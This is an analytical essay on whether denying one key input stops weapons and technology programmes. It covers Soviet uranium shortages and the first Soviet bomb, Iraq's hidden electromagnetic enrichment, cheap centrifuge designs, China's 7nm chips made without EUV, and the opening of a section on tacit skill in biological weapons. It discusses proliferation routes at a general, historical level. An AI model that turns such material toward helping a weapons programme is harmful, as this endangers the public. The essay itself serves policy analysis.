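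Few people would mine uranium voluntarily. At the end of 1944 the whole Soviet uranium industry employed only 500 people. Donkeys carried the ore in loads of 75 to 100 kilograms along mountain paths, from deposits up to 450 kilometres from the processing plant. In December 1944 Stalin handed the mines to the NKVD, the security ministry that ran the prison camps. It sent prisoners with mining experience and Crimean Tatars whom the state had deported. According to Medvedev, 18,000 people worked at Combine No. 6 in 1950, 7,210 of them prisoners.

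At Jáchymov, 3,563 of the 7,966 employees in 1948 were German prisoners of war. A Soviet doctor who visited the East German mines in 1957 found them cramped and badly ventilated, with frequent fires and temperatures of up to 70°C. Many miners developed silicosis, a lung disease caused by dust. About 80 per cent of the cases began between 1949 and 1951, when managers sacrificed working conditions to raise output.

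Groves himself had written that Russia could use its ore if it ignored the cost. He wrongly treated this as a remote possibility, although the United States had just spent nearly $2 billion on the bomb without expecting a profit. Gordin thinks that Groves identified the right obstacles, including the uranium shortage and the ruined state of Soviet industry, but overlooked that Stalin could push an impoverished country into building a bomb and strip factories from Eastern Europe to help.

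### One route instead of several

The Americans had built plants for several methods at once, and three of the four executives estimated how long the Soviets would need to copy one of these plants. But a first bomb required only one method, so its date depended on whichever method was quickest for the Soviets.

Medvedev explains that Kurchatov chose plutonium partly because uranium was scarce. Making plutonium lowers the share of uranium-235 in the fuel only slightly, from 0.71 to 0.69 per cent, so the same uranium could later go to an enrichment plant. *Analysis of the Size and Quality of Uranium Inventories in Russia* reports that the Soviets made virtually all their highly enriched uranium from fuel that had already been through the plutonium reactors.

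The first Soviet bomb therefore depended on a plant like Hanford, not on a diffusion plant, for which Rafferty had allowed ten years. Carpenter's lower estimate of four years would have dated a Hanford-type plant to mid-1949. The Soviet plutonium reactor started in mid-1948, so that estimate was only about a year too long.

Houghton calls Groves's mistake "mirror-imaging", the assumption that the Soviets would do everything as the Americans had. This is only partly right, because the Soviets did give priority to reproducing the plutonium bomb dropped on Nagasaki, as *Soviet atomic bomb project* notes. Groves was wrong to assume that they would have to copy the whole industrial effort.

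Spies made the copying easier. By late 1942 Kurchatov had more than 200 intelligence reports on the American programme. Groves knew more than other forecasters about Soviet spying, but Gordin finds no sign that he allowed for it. Rafferty told the committee in 1945 that full information about the diffusion plant, obtained by spying or otherwise, could cut his estimate from ten years to three. It is hard to see, then, why Groves insisted in 1948 that the Soviets would still need at least ten years even with complete blueprints. But spies could not supply uranium, and more than two years after those reports reached him, Kurchatov still had only seven tonnes of oxide.

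### The calcium shipments

American intelligence had good evidence that the Soviet programme was moving quickly. In December 1946 a chemical engineer reported that a factory at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, was making very pure calcium and sending it to the Soviet Union. Such calcium can turn uranium compounds into metal, and the analysts could think of no other use for so much of it. By January the factory was shipping 30 tons a month, while the United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. The analysts calculated that this was enough to produce up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month, and concluded that the Soviets seemed to be building two plutonium reactors.

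They then rejected this conclusion because of their estimate of Soviet ore. In a report of June 1947, they put it at 514 tons of uranium oxide in hand and 2,200 tons of uranium in reserve, which they judged too little for such a large project. They decided that the Soviets had at most a small pilot reactor. But the oxide in hand alone contained about twice the uranium that Kurchatov had asked for. The estimate was therefore no reason to doubt that the Soviets could build one bomb, though it may have been a reason to doubt that they could build a large arsenal.

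The same report also gave a worst case, based on the 31 months the Americans had taken from their first reactor (December 1942) to their first bomb test (July 1945). If the Soviets had a pilot reactor by June 1947 and worked at the same pace, they could have a bomb in January 1950. In fact their first reactor had been running since December 1946, and 31 months from then is July 1949. They tested their first bomb on 29 August 1949.

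Steury argues that American experience was a poor guide to the Soviet timetable because it left out the help the Soviets had from spies, German scientists and the knowledge that a bomb would work. The close match may be partly luck, with these advantages offsetting poor ore and a ruined economy. Even so, the American timetable gave a much better date than the analysts' preferred one. On 24 August 1949, five days before the test, they again named mid-1953 as the most probable date.

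A month after the test, Willard Machle, the CIA's head of scientific intelligence, complained to the agency's director about an "almost total failure" to predict it. He blamed estimates of Soviet uranium that rested entirely on pre-war geology.

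## Iraq and the gas centrifuge: old and simple methods

Since the 1950s the United States and its allies have tried to slow the spread of nuclear weapons by denying other countries the equipment to make them. Export officials block sales, and intelligence analysts look for suspicious purchases. Both tend to focus on the most advanced methods, which their own countries use. But a country that wants a few bombs may need only an older method.

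Peter Zimmerman's essay *Proliferation* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 1994), which uses Iraq as its main example, argues that a state doesn't need the gold medal in military technology to deter its neighbours, because bronze is enough. Long-range rockets entered service in 1944 and atomic bombs in 1945, so neither requires anything invented since. If Zimmerman is right, a country that cannot get modern equipment may still be able to build a bomb.

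### What the inspectors found

Iraq belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries promise not to build nuclear weapons. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that checks compliance, visited Iraq's declared nuclear facilities twice a year. Shortly before Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program was exposed, the agency's head of safeguards called the country's conduct "exemplary", according to *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions*, a 2012 book by the political scientist Jacques Hymans.

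Iraq had been working secretly on enrichment since about 1982, the year after Israeli aircraft destroyed its Osirak reactor. Most Western experts who suspected a secret programme expected it to use gas centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that separate heavier and lighter isotopes. Iraq was working on centrifuges, but its main effort went into electromagnetic separation, which sorts the isotopes with large magnets. The United States had used this method for the first atomic bombs, then dropped it in favour of gaseous diffusion. The New York Times' *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program* (1991) reported that American analysts had discounted the method because it was slow and inefficient.

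The programme came to light after the Gulf War of early 1991, when the United Nations sent inspectors to Iraq. Thorne (1992), in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq*, describes how the first team visited Tarmiya, a site north of Baghdad where Iraq claimed to make transformers. The inspectors noticed that its electricity supply was far too big for a transformer factory. Soon afterwards an Iraqi engineer defected and described a huge electromagnetic project. Experts who had worked on the same method in the Manhattan Project helped to interpret the team's photographs of Tarmiya. In late June inspectors chased a convoy of nearly a hundred trucks and photographed the magnets on board. Iraq admitted to the programme on 7 July.

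Davis and Kay, two of the inspectors, wrote the fullest early account, *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, in July 1992. They explain that the Iraqis started from unclassified American data and needed only equipment that any research laboratory could buy. Iraq also had cheap electricity to spare. Its officials said they had rejected gaseous diffusion partly because buying the supplies would have attracted attention. So export controls steered Iraq towards a method they did not cover.

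The analysts knew the history of electromagnetic separation but drew the wrong conclusion from it. The United States abandoned the method because another was cheaper, not because it had failed. Cost matters much less to a country that wants its first bomb than to one that wants to enrich uranium for decades. The method had also improved since 1945, although nobody had been trying to improve it. Thorne points to 46 years of progress in computers and particle accelerators, and Davis and Kay partly blame the intelligence error on analysts' failure to allow for such gains. An abandoned technology can become easier to use because the general-purpose tools it depends on keep getting better.

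### How close Iraq was

Davis and Kay estimated that the programme had employed 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers and was worth perhaps $5–10 billion in total. They also estimated that Iraq was 18 to 30 months away from having enough material for a bomb.

There are good reasons to doubt that timetable. It comes from the summary at the start of their article, and the article itself is more cautious. When the war began, 8 of the 70 separators planned for the main building at Tarmiya were running and workers were assembling 17 more. With all 70 working as designed, the plant would have made enough enriched uranium for one or two bombs a year. If they worked equally well, 25 separators would have needed about 17 to 34 months to make enough for one bomb, which is close to the published estimate. But the eight machines were still under development, and one of them was available for only 15 to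 25 per cent of the time, against a target of 55 per cent. Workers had been installing about one separator a month, so the remaining 62 would have taken about five years.

The plant had also produced very little. Iraq declared about 600 grams of uranium averaging 4 per cent uranium-235, or roughly 24 grams of the isotope, compared with a critical mass of 46 kilograms. Davis and Kay thought highly of the Iraqi engineers and their equipment, but wrote that they did not know whether Iraq could have made the full plant work.

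Other early estimates were more alarming. In July 1991, the Los Angeles Times opinion article *If Iraq Can Go Nuclear, Any Third-Rate Power Can* reported that knowledgeable people believed Iraq would have tested a bomb by the end of that year. It also wrongly suggested that Iraq might already have "massive amounts" of enriched uranium. Analysts had overlooked the method before the war, and some commentators then overestimated what Iraq had achieved with it.

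Even the cost is uncertain. Hymans (2012), in *Botching the Bomb*, puts it at $1 billion, a tenth to a fifth of the inspectors' figure. The two estimates probably cover different things, since Davis and Kay give an estimated cost of $2–3 billion for the Tarmiya complex alone.

Scholars still disagree about what would have happened without the war. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who studied the programme from archives and interviews, argues that Iraq could have succeeded during the 1990s if Saddam Hussein had not invaded Kuwait. VCDNP (2017), a research centre in Vienna, published a summary of her argument. A few years before her book came out, Hymans's *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation* dismissed such speculation, arguing that Saddam had lost faith in the project by the time of the invasion. Saddam invaded without waiting for a nuclear weapon, and during the bombing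 his government ordered its top nuclear workers to stay inside their facilities as human shields. This is fair evidence of Saddam's priorities in 1990 and 1991, but weaker evidence of whether the engineers could have succeeded.

Since Iraq never made a bomb, its programme shows only that experts can overlook a route, not that the route would have worked for Iraq. South Africa succeeded with an unusual route. According to a review by the physicist Jeremy Bernstein in the New York Review of Books, its scientists adapted an enrichment method that nobody had used on an industrial scale. They made enough uranium for seven bombs before the government gave up the programme in 1989.

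### Kemp's study of centrifuges

The Iraqi plant was enormous and used a great deal of electricity. A small centrifuge plant needs much less of both space and power, so a simple centrifuge would make the spread of nuclear weapons harder to stop. Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argues that nearly every state could now build one.

R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT and former State Department adviser, distinguishes the "basic" centrifuge, a 1960s design, from the higher-performance machines that came later. He argues that a state could make the basic kind without foreign help or any material that governments could realistically control. The later machines each enrich more uranium, which matters to a company selling reactor fuel, but a government that wants a few bombs can build more of the basic ones.

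The basic design was itself a simplification. The Manhattan Project had tried centrifuges and given up because they kept breaking down. After the war the Austrian scientist Gernot Zippe, then a prisoner in the Soviet Union, helped to develop a much simpler machine that ran reliably. The National Security Archive (2012), which publishes declassified American documents, recounts that American officials heard about it from Zippe in 1957 and hired him to reproduce it in a small laboratory in Virginia. They then asked the company Union Carbide how easily other countries could build a secret centrifuge plant. The company gave these estimates of the time needed:

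| Type of country | Examples | 1960 estimate | 1964 estimate | 1964, with knowledge of American work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly industrial | Germany, Sweden | 5 years | 8 years | 5 years |
| Intermediate | Israel, Brazil | 6.5 years | about 9 years | about 7 years |
| Non-industrial | Cuba, Egypt | 8 years, with foreign help | not possible alone | about 9 years, with advisers and imported equipment |

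Between the two studies, a Union Carbide team of no more than 15 people built a working group of linked centrifuges within 15 months. This is striking evidence that the task does not need a Manhattan Project. But the team had Zippe's results and the support of American industry, and the company's estimates for other countries went up afterwards. The company also thought that the least industrial countries could not do it alone. Kemp's claim about "nearly all states" therefore depends on what has changed since the 1960s. He argues that the requirements have stayed the same while ordinary manufacturing has improved, so the technical barrier gradually disappeared during the 1970s and 1980s.

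To test this, Kemp examined the history of 21 centrifuge programmes in 20 countries. He spoke with technical directors from nearly a dozen nations, including Pakistan and Iran, according to his interview in MIT News' *3 Questions*. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) quotes his finding that 14 countries succeeded with "only a minimum of technical and human resources". In *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, counts 13 of the 20 that managed without outside help. By either count, about two-thirds of the countries did it largely by themselves.

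That is a high success rate, but the sample includes only countries that tried. Several, such as Sweden and Italy, were rich industrial states. Countries with few engineers are less likely to start a centrifuge programme, so the survey provides less evidence about them. For those countries, Kemp has to rely on his argument about how little the basic machine requires.

Kemp concludes that governments can no longer rely on denying technology, and that existing policies would not have stopped the programmes he studied. By 1960, American officials had already recognised that secrecy could limit only the spread of the latest advances. Kemp wants governments to pay more attention to why states want nuclear weapons, including threats from their neighbours and the status that a bomb brings. Most countries that could build one have chosen not to. He would still keep export controls, because they limit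 the spread of better centrifuges and make other routes to the bomb harder.

### Why so many projects failed

Hymans found that later nuclear weapons projects were slower and less successful than early ones, the opposite of what we would expect if bombs had become easier to build. All seven countries that began a dedicated weapons project before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that began later, three succeeded, after an average of about 17 years. Six failed, and Iran's project was still unresolved when he wrote.

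The numbers are small, but chance is a poor explanation. Excluding Iran, six of the 16 projects failed, and all six were among the nine later ones. If the failures had fallen at random, that would have happened only about once in a hundred times.

Hymans blames management. Most early projects were in states with professional civil services, where scientists had some control over their own work. Many later ones were under rulers who ruled through fear and patronage. In Iraq, Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamel took over the programme in 1987. When he asked the head of the centrifuge team how long the first machine would take, the man thought two years but was frightened into saying one. Kamel gave him 45 days. In the rush, an expensive part cracked on its first test run.

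Libya is an even clearer case. It bought a complete centrifuge package from the network of Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan but could not make it work. When inspectors arrived after Libya gave up its weapons program in 2003, much of the equipment was still in its packing crates. According to Bernstein's review, the IAEA had earlier sent instructors to Libya to teach nuclear physics and engineering, but nobody came to the lectures.

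Hymans calculates that the countries that failed had a higher average income per person at the start than those that succeeded, so money does not explain the difference. China was poor and in political turmoil, yet it tested a bomb nine years after starting, three years ahead of schedule. Hymans credits the project's leader, General Nie Rongzhen, who protected the scientists from Mao's interference.

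Hymans's account of Iraq may still put too much weight on Kamel. Hibbs (2013) writes in *You Can’t Always Get What You Want*, a review of Hymans's book, that Kamel abruptly dropped the electromagnetic programme in favour of centrifuges in 1987. But Davis and Kay found that workers were installing separators at Tarmiya in 1990, so the programme must have survived or restarted. Kamel made a difficult project worse, but the electromagnetic plant would have been slow to build under any manager.

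Kemp and Hymans disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Like Hymans, Kemp thinks a state must know how to run a research programme, and names Libya and possibly Iraq as states that did not. They also count different states. Kemp includes stable industrial states that learned to enrich uranium and never wanted a bomb, while Hymans counts only states that set out to build one. After 1970, many of the states best able to build a bomb had promised not to, so a larger share of those that tried were badly run. A simple centrifuge can therefore be within reach of most states even if most states that want a bomb are bad at building things.

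Jenkins describes export controls as a further hurdle that slows a state down, because it has to develop the technology itself and find its own mistakes. Controls can also expose a buyer. By the end of the 1980s, Kamel's purchases for the centrifuge programme were so blatant that even inattentive governments had begun to notice, while the electromagnetic programme, which needed few controlled goods, stayed hidden until after the war. But controls cannot account for most of the slowdown that Hymans describes, because governments enforced them seriously only from the 1990s, when projects had already been getting slower for at least 20 years.

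### When a crude method is enough

A crude method can replace a refined one only if an inefficient process still gives a good enough product. Uranium-235 is the same material whichever method separates it, so the output of an inefficient plant works just as well in a bomb. But a blacksmith with a sledgehammer can't make a wristwatch, however long he works. Computer chips fall in between, because a cruder process can make them slower as well as more expensive.

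The actor also has to accept the waste. A company could not have sold uranium from Tarmiya at a profit, but a government that wants a weapon can ignore the cost, as the Soviet Union did with its poor ore. Its limit is the total supply of whatever the crude method uses up, such as ore, labour or electricity. Iraq had hydroelectric capacity that was often idle, but a country already short of power would have found the same method much harder.

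How much time the method needs depends on the quantity. If a plant takes s years to set up and then makes r units a year, the actor has q units after

t = s + q/r

years. Suppose a refined plant takes eight years to set up and makes ten units a year, while a crude one takes two years and makes one unit a year. An actor who needs three units gets them after five years from the crude plant and after 8.3 years from the refined one. For 100 units, the crude plant takes 102 years and the refined one 18. The crude plant is quicker for anything under about seven units. If the actor can afford ten crude plants, it gets ten units a year after only two years, and the refined plant never catches up.

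Analysts who judge a method by its cost per unit are therefore likely to underestimate it as a route to a first weapon. They may be right that it could never support a large arsenal. But a neighbouring country has to worry about the first bomb, and set-up time often matters more for that than yearly output.

An actor that builds more plants to make up for inefficiency also has more to manage and more to hide. Iraq needed thousands of staff and a power supply that inspectors noticed on their first visit, and its government was bad at managing large technical projects. The basic centrifuge avoids much of this problem because a small team can develop it, which is why Kemp's argument is more worrying than the Iraqi case. But Iraq's centrifuge team failed under Kamel even with imported designs and equipment.

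## Advanced chips in China without the best machines

Since 2019 the United States and its allies have kept extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines out of China to limit the computer chips that Chinese companies can make. These machines use EUV light to print circuits, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. The missing-prerequisite argument is that without EUV machines China cannot make advanced chips, and so cannot get enough computing power to compete in artificial intelligence. *Breakthroughs or Boasts?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains why withholding the machines seemed such a good way to limit China's progress. AI depends on data, algorithms and computing power, and computing power needs physical equipment that governments can withhold.

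### Why EUV looked like a hard limit

Factories make chips on thin discs of silicon called wafers. In lithography, a machine projects a pattern from a template, called a mask, onto a light-sensitive coating on the wafer. The factory then etches the pattern into the material underneath. It repeats this for dozens of layers, then cuts the wafer into chips.

Light cannot print details much finer than its own wavelength. The closest spacing of lines (the pitch) that one exposure can print is

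pitch = 2kλ/NA

where λ is the wavelength, NA describes how wide a cone of light the lens can focus, and k depends on the process but cannot go below 0.25. The older machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. heise online's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology* gives the wavelengths as 193 nanometres for DUV and 13.5 for EUV. The best DUV machines are immersion machines, which put water between the lens and the wafer to raise NA to about 1.35. Their smallest possible pitch is then about 71 nanometres. For EUV, with an NA of 0.33, it is about 20.

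Chips of the "7nm" generation have wires about 40 nanometres apart. (Chip generation names are labels, not measurements.) A single exposure can print wires this close together with EUV but not with DUV.

An EUV machine is also extremely hard to copy. According to AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, each machine has more than 100,000 components, and ASML relies on 5,100 suppliers. ASML had demonstration machines in 2006, but chipmakers did not use EUV in commercial production until 2019.

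The 71-nanometre limit is physical, but it applies to a single exposure, and a factory can expose the same layer more than once. Bickerton's argument against the Moon rocket had a similar flaw.

### Splitting one layer into several exposures

Engineers call the technique multiple patterning. Suppose a layer needs a line every 40 nanometres and the machine can print one only every 80. In the simplest version, the factory works as follows:

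1. It coats the wafer, prints every second line, and etches those lines into a hard layer underneath.
2. It coats the wafer again and prints the missing lines from a second mask, shifted by 40 nanometres.
3. It etches the new lines between the old ones.

Third and fourth exposures can add more lines, but factories now prefer another method for the finest patterns, according to the industry site SemiWiki. They print coarse lines once, cover the sides of each line with a thin film, and remove the original lines. Two thin walls remain where each line stood, which doubles the number of lines. Repeating the process gives four times the original number. The thickness of the film sets the spacing between neighbouring lines, so the spacing does not depend on aligning separate exposures.

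This method produces only long parallel lines. The factory needs further exposures to cut them into the separate wires of a circuit, and the cuts have to land on the right lines.

### What SMIC has made

TSMC of Taiwan, the world's leading chip manufacturer, began making 7nm chips in 2018 with DUV machines and multiple patterning, and switched to EUV only later. Anyone who expected the EUV ban to keep China from 7nm overlooked an older method that had already worked, much as analysts overlooked Iraq's magnets.

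SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, was shipping its first 7nm chips by 2022. In August 2023 Huawei, which had lost access to TSMC in 2020, released a phone with a 7nm-class SMIC chip, the Kirin 9000s. By October 2026 Huawei had shipped more than 100 million devices with Kirin chips since then, according to *華為首款邏輯折疊晶片量產 麒麟9050系列晶體管密度增53%* from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網.

SMIC's next process, N+3, appeared in Huawei's Kirin 9030 in late 2025. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, cut the chip open and measured its parts. SMIC seems to have printed a pattern with a pitch of 128 nanometres and halved the pitch twice, to 32 nanometres. The chip's logic has 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre, compared with 107.7 million for TSMC's N6, an improved 7nm process that does use EUV.

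This is still short of 5nm, which TSMC reached in 2020. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) found the process "significantly less scaled" than commercial 5nm processes. Ahmad and Wagner think a future SMIC process could reach 138 million transistors per square millimetre without EUV, about the same as TSMC's 5nm. N+3 is 18 per cent less dense than that. They expect the next step to be harder than the last, because more layers would need two rounds of doubling.

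Transistor density also makes the chip look better than it is. It performs about as well as the chips in the best Android phones of three years earlier. Its fastest processor core draws 4.5 watts, while Apple's low-power core does 20 per cent more work on one watt. A data centre can partly make up for this by using more chips and more electricity.

### What the extra exposures cost

The DUV exposures themselves are cheap. Semiconductor Engineering's *Single Vs. Multi-Patterning EUV* reports that the most demanding wiring layers at 7nm need three DUV exposures in place of one EUV exposure. SemiWiki, using industry cost estimates from 2021, finds that two DUV exposures cost much less than one EUV exposure, and that four cost less than two EUV exposures. Four DUV exposures also use slightly less energy than one EUV exposure.

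Lithography is also only part of the cost of a wafer, so a state that wanted the chips could easily pay twice as much for it. An early SemiAnalysis calculation found that doubling lithography costs for an older, 14nm-class process would raise the cost of each wafer by about 19 per cent.

Alignment is a bigger problem. ASML's best immersion machines place one pattern on another to within about 2.5 nanometres. If two exposures are each off by that much in opposite directions, they are misaligned by 5 nanometres, which is a serious error when wires repeat every 32.5 nanometres. Each additional exposure adds another chance of misalignment and keeps the wafer in the factory longer, so the same machines finish fewer wafers.

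These errors reduce the yield, the share of chips that work. As an invented example, suppose a chip has 20 critical layers and each exposure has a 99.8 per cent chance of causing no fatal defect. With n exposures, the yield is 0.998ⁿ. A chip with four times the area has four times as many places for a defect, so its yield is the smaller chip's yield raised to the fourth power.

| | One exposure per layer | Four exposures per layer |
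|---|---|---|
| Exposures in total | 20 | 80 |
| Yield of a phone-sized chip (140 mm²) | 96% | 85% |
| Yield of a chip four times as large | 85% | 53% |
| Working large chips per wafer | about 83 | about 52 |

The phone maker loses about a tenth of its output, but the maker of large chips loses more than a third. AI chips are usually much larger than phone chips, so multiple patterning reduces the share of usable AI chips by more than a successful phone would suggest.

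The result is also sensitive to small changes in the success rate per exposure. At 98.5 per cent, the phone-sized chip's yield would be 74 per cent with one exposure per layer and 30 per cent with four.

### Huawei's stacked chips

To work around the limits of DUV, Huawei stacks one layer of circuits on top of another, a technique it calls LogicFolding. Signals then travel a short way up or down instead of a long way across the chip, which saves time and power. On 13 October 2026, Huawei announced that its first such chip, the Kirin 9050 Pro, was in mass production.

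*华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes photographs of the inside of Huawei's Kirin 9050 Pro chip. The chip has two pieces of silicon, each about 121 square millimetres, one for computing and one for memory. Huawei says transistor density rose from 155 million to 238 million per square millimetre, and that the part of the chip that runs AI programs uses 66 per cent less power for the same performance.

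Ahmad and Wagner point out that Huawei calculates this density gain by counting the transistors in all the layers but only the area of the package. With two layers, 238 million transistors per square millimetre of package is 119 million per square millimetre of silicon, which is less than the 155 million of the earlier chip. (The 155 million is Huawei's figure. Ahmad and Wagner, who count differently, measured 113 million for that chip.) Stacking therefore improves each chip but uses more silicon to make it, and China is short of factory capacity for advanced silicon.

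Huawei also projects that by 2031 its chips will match the density of a 1.4nm process, the generation leading manufacturers are now working towards. Ahmad and Wagner convert this to 295 million transistors per square millimetre. By the same count, a stacked AI chip that the American company AMD planned for 2026 would have 460 million, so Huawei's projection may come true without China catching up. Jacobs, in *Huawei says it can build 1.4nm chips without ASML's most advanced machines*, adds that stacked circuits trap heat and that Huawei has released no independent data comparing its newest designs with competitors' chips.

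Huawei doesn't present stacking as a full replacement for EUV. According to ChinaTechNews' *Huawei Admits China Lacks EUV Hardware, Bets on Radical 'Logic Folding' Architecture* (2026), Huawei executive Richard Yu acknowledged in October that China still relies on DUV and said EUV remains essential for advanced chips.

### Making one, making a profit and making enough

SMIC has shown that China can make an advanced chip without EUV at commercial scale, by producing a phone chip that sells in the tens of millions.

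It is less clear whether SMIC makes such chips at a profit. Tom's Hardware's *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* reports that the company kept 25.3 per cent of its revenue after production costs in the second quarter of 2026. *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026) reports record revenue again in the third quarter. But these results cover the whole company, which mostly makes older chips, so the 7nm line could be losing money. SMIC can also charge Chinese AI companies more because export controls have cut them off from TSMC.

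The chips would probably struggle to compete in an open market. In Digital Citizen's *Zeiss CEO Says China Needs EUV Tools to Compete*, an executive at Zeiss, which makes the mirrors for ASML's machines, says he thinks China can make some 5nm-class chips with DUV but can compete commercially only at around 7nm. He has an interest in saying so because Zeiss profits from EUV, but Stokel-Walker (2026), in *China can make advanced chips without EUV, but the bill keeps growing*, also reports that experts doubt going further would be profitable. A government that wants the chips for strategic reasons may not care whether they make a profit.

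China does not yet make enough advanced chips for AI. Huawei aims to produce about 750,000 of its main AI processor, the Ascend 950PR, in 2026, but Tom's Hardware expects this to fall short of demand (*Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*). In *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, Liang and Li (2026) call the shortage of factory capacity a more immediate constraint than chip design.

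Only rough estimates of that capacity exist. MForum.ru's *Китай нарастит производство передовых чипов в 5 раз за 2 года?* (2026), relaying a report in Nikkei Asia, puts it at about 20,000 advanced wafers, apparently per month. The goal is 100,000 a month within one or two years and 500,000 by 2030. The same article repeats a rumour that only 30 per cent of SMIC's 7nm chips work.

Huawei's phone sales offer a rough check on these numbers. Sales of a hundred million devices in 38 months would require about 2.6 million chips a month. A wafer has room for about 450 chips the size of the Kirin 9030. If 85 per cent of them worked, Huawei's devices would use about 7,000 wafers a month. If only 30 per cent did, they would use nearly 20,000, leaving no capacity for other chips. So either the yield is higher than rumoured or the capacity is larger than estimated.

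By the same arithmetic, AI chips probably take a modest share of the wafers. Even with only 30 good chips per wafer, 750,000 single-chip processors would need 25,000 wafers, little more than a month's output. If each processor contains several large chips, they would need a few months' output. If so, the government could increase the supply of AI chips without new machines by taking wafers away from phones. MForum.ru expects the state to allocate capacity among customers, with Huawei as the largest. Moving wafers to AI chips would not increase the supply if something else, such as fast memory, were the bottleneck.

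### Chinese lithography machines

All of China's advanced chips so far have been made with imported ASML machines. China bought about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024, and can still buy some less advanced immersion models. To expand production much further without Dutch permission, it needs to build its own machines.

Tom's Hardware (2026) reviewed the state of Chinese lithography in August. A state-owned company, Shanghai Aishengna, has reportedly begun making immersion DUV machines, with about five due in 2026 and 20 in 2027. ASML installs about 130 a year. The first Chinese machines will go to factories for testing rather than full production, and many of their critical components come from Japan. Nobody has published the machines' speed or accuracy.

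The EUV effort is further behind. Jacobs's *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine* summarises a Reuters investigation of a secret laboratory in Shenzhen. By early 2025, engineers there had built a prototype that fills most of a factory floor and uses parts from old ASML machines. It produces EUV light but has made no chips. The official target for working chips is 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic. One Chinese research group has reached about 100 watts of EUV light, compared with about 600 in ASML's production machines.

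Making a working chip would still leave China a long way from large-scale production. In June 2026, the AI Futures Project published forecasts based on how long ASML took. It judged the Shenzhen prototype roughly equal to ASML's demonstration machines of 2006 to 2008, which came 12 to 14 years before TSMC's first 5nm production in 2020. Adding that gap to 2025 gives 2037 to 2039 for large-scale Chinese EUV production. The same method gives 2033 to 2036 for Chinese DUV machines that can make 7nm chips in quantity. A second method, which compares whole industries rather than machines, gives wider ranges that end in 2044 for EUV and 2038 for DUV.

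The time a pioneer took to develop a technology can be a good guide to how long a follower will take, as it was for the first Soviet bomb. But the Soviet Union needed only enough plutonium for one bomb, while a chip factory needs machines that run reliably every day and cost little enough to be worth using.

China also has advantages that ASML lacked. It knows which approach works, so it can avoid the ones that failed, and the state funds the project. It has hired former ASML engineers for their tacit knowledge, and people in the project say the prototype would have been nearly impossible without that knowledge. But Chinese suppliers of mirrors, lasers and chemicals have much less experience than ASML's. The forecasters think these factors could make the dates earlier or later, but they want strong evidence before believing any date in the 2020s.

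China may also find a way to make advanced chips without EUV machines. Jiang (2026), in *Chinese chip start-up launches 8-inch production line pilot for 2D chips*, reports on a Shanghai company that makes chips from extremely thin materials instead of ordinary silicon. The company hopes to match 5nm chips by 2029, but so far has only a pilot line.

### Whether the controls work

The case for export controls is that they limit volume. China can make advanced chips, but not enough of them, and each is worse than its foreign rivals. The scarce machines are hard to smuggle. Banned AI processors reach China through Hong Kong and Singapore, but a lithography machine can weigh 180 tons, according to Tom's Hardware's *China bets on DUV as EUV blockade reshapes chipmaking*. A bill in the US Congress, the MATCH Act, would tighten controls by stopping the sale of immersion DUV machines to China's main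 chipmakers and the servicing of those they already have.

The argument against export controls is that they speed up China's switch to domestic equipment and chips. Chinese-made equipment rose from about 10 per cent of Chinese chip factories' purchases to 35 per cent in three years. Ma, writing in the state-run Global Times, cites industry observers who call the shift to domestic chips irreversible whatever the US does. Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is also spreading its knowledge by licensing its 7nm processes to another manufacturer at the government's direction, which makes controls aimed at SMIC alone less effective.

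The Chinese government wanted domestic lithography machines long before the export controls. It backed a company to build DUV machines in 2002 and made domestic EUV a goal in 2015. But China's chipmakers preferred ASML's machines to domestic ones. In 2023 a Chinese semiconductor executive told the Financial Times that "no chip manufacturer has ever dared to activate such a machine" in its factory. SMIC is now testing a Chinese immersion machine. The controls probably changed the chipmakers' minds more than the government's, which matters because a new lithography machine improves only when a factory uses it on real wafers.

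Even so, substitution has gone slowest in lithography. Chinese companies supply more than 40 per cent of the equipment for etching and for depositing thin films, but only 18 per cent for lithography, mostly for older chips and packaging. For now the evidence favours those who say the controls limit how many advanced chips China can make. But the controls slow production without preventing it, and the AI Futures Project's own dates suggest that the limit will loosen in the 2030s. How much the delay matters depends on how much computing power dangerous AI turns out to need.

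## Biological weapons: is hands-on skill the missing prerequisite?

Governments could try to slow the spread of atomic bombs and advanced chips by withholding a material or a machine. They have less to withhold in biology, because researchers have published most of the methods and ordinary laboratories use the same kinds of equipment. The missing-prerequisite argument about biological weapons is therefore usually about tacit knowledge, the hands-on skill that written instructions cannot teach. The argument is that untrained people will fail in the laboratory however much they read. If that is true, an AI model that explains biology well adds little danger, because explanations were already easy to find.

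### Programmes that failed despite money and instructions

In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, the biodefence scholar Ben Ouagrham-Gormley supports this argument with the history of state programmes. A Soviet institute designed a biological weapon and sent samples and detailed instructions to a factory in Kazakhstan, but the factory's staff could not make it. They filled the gaps in their knowledge only when the designers came to work beside them, and adapting the process to the new site then took three more years. The whole transfer took five years, and the resulting weapon differed from the original.

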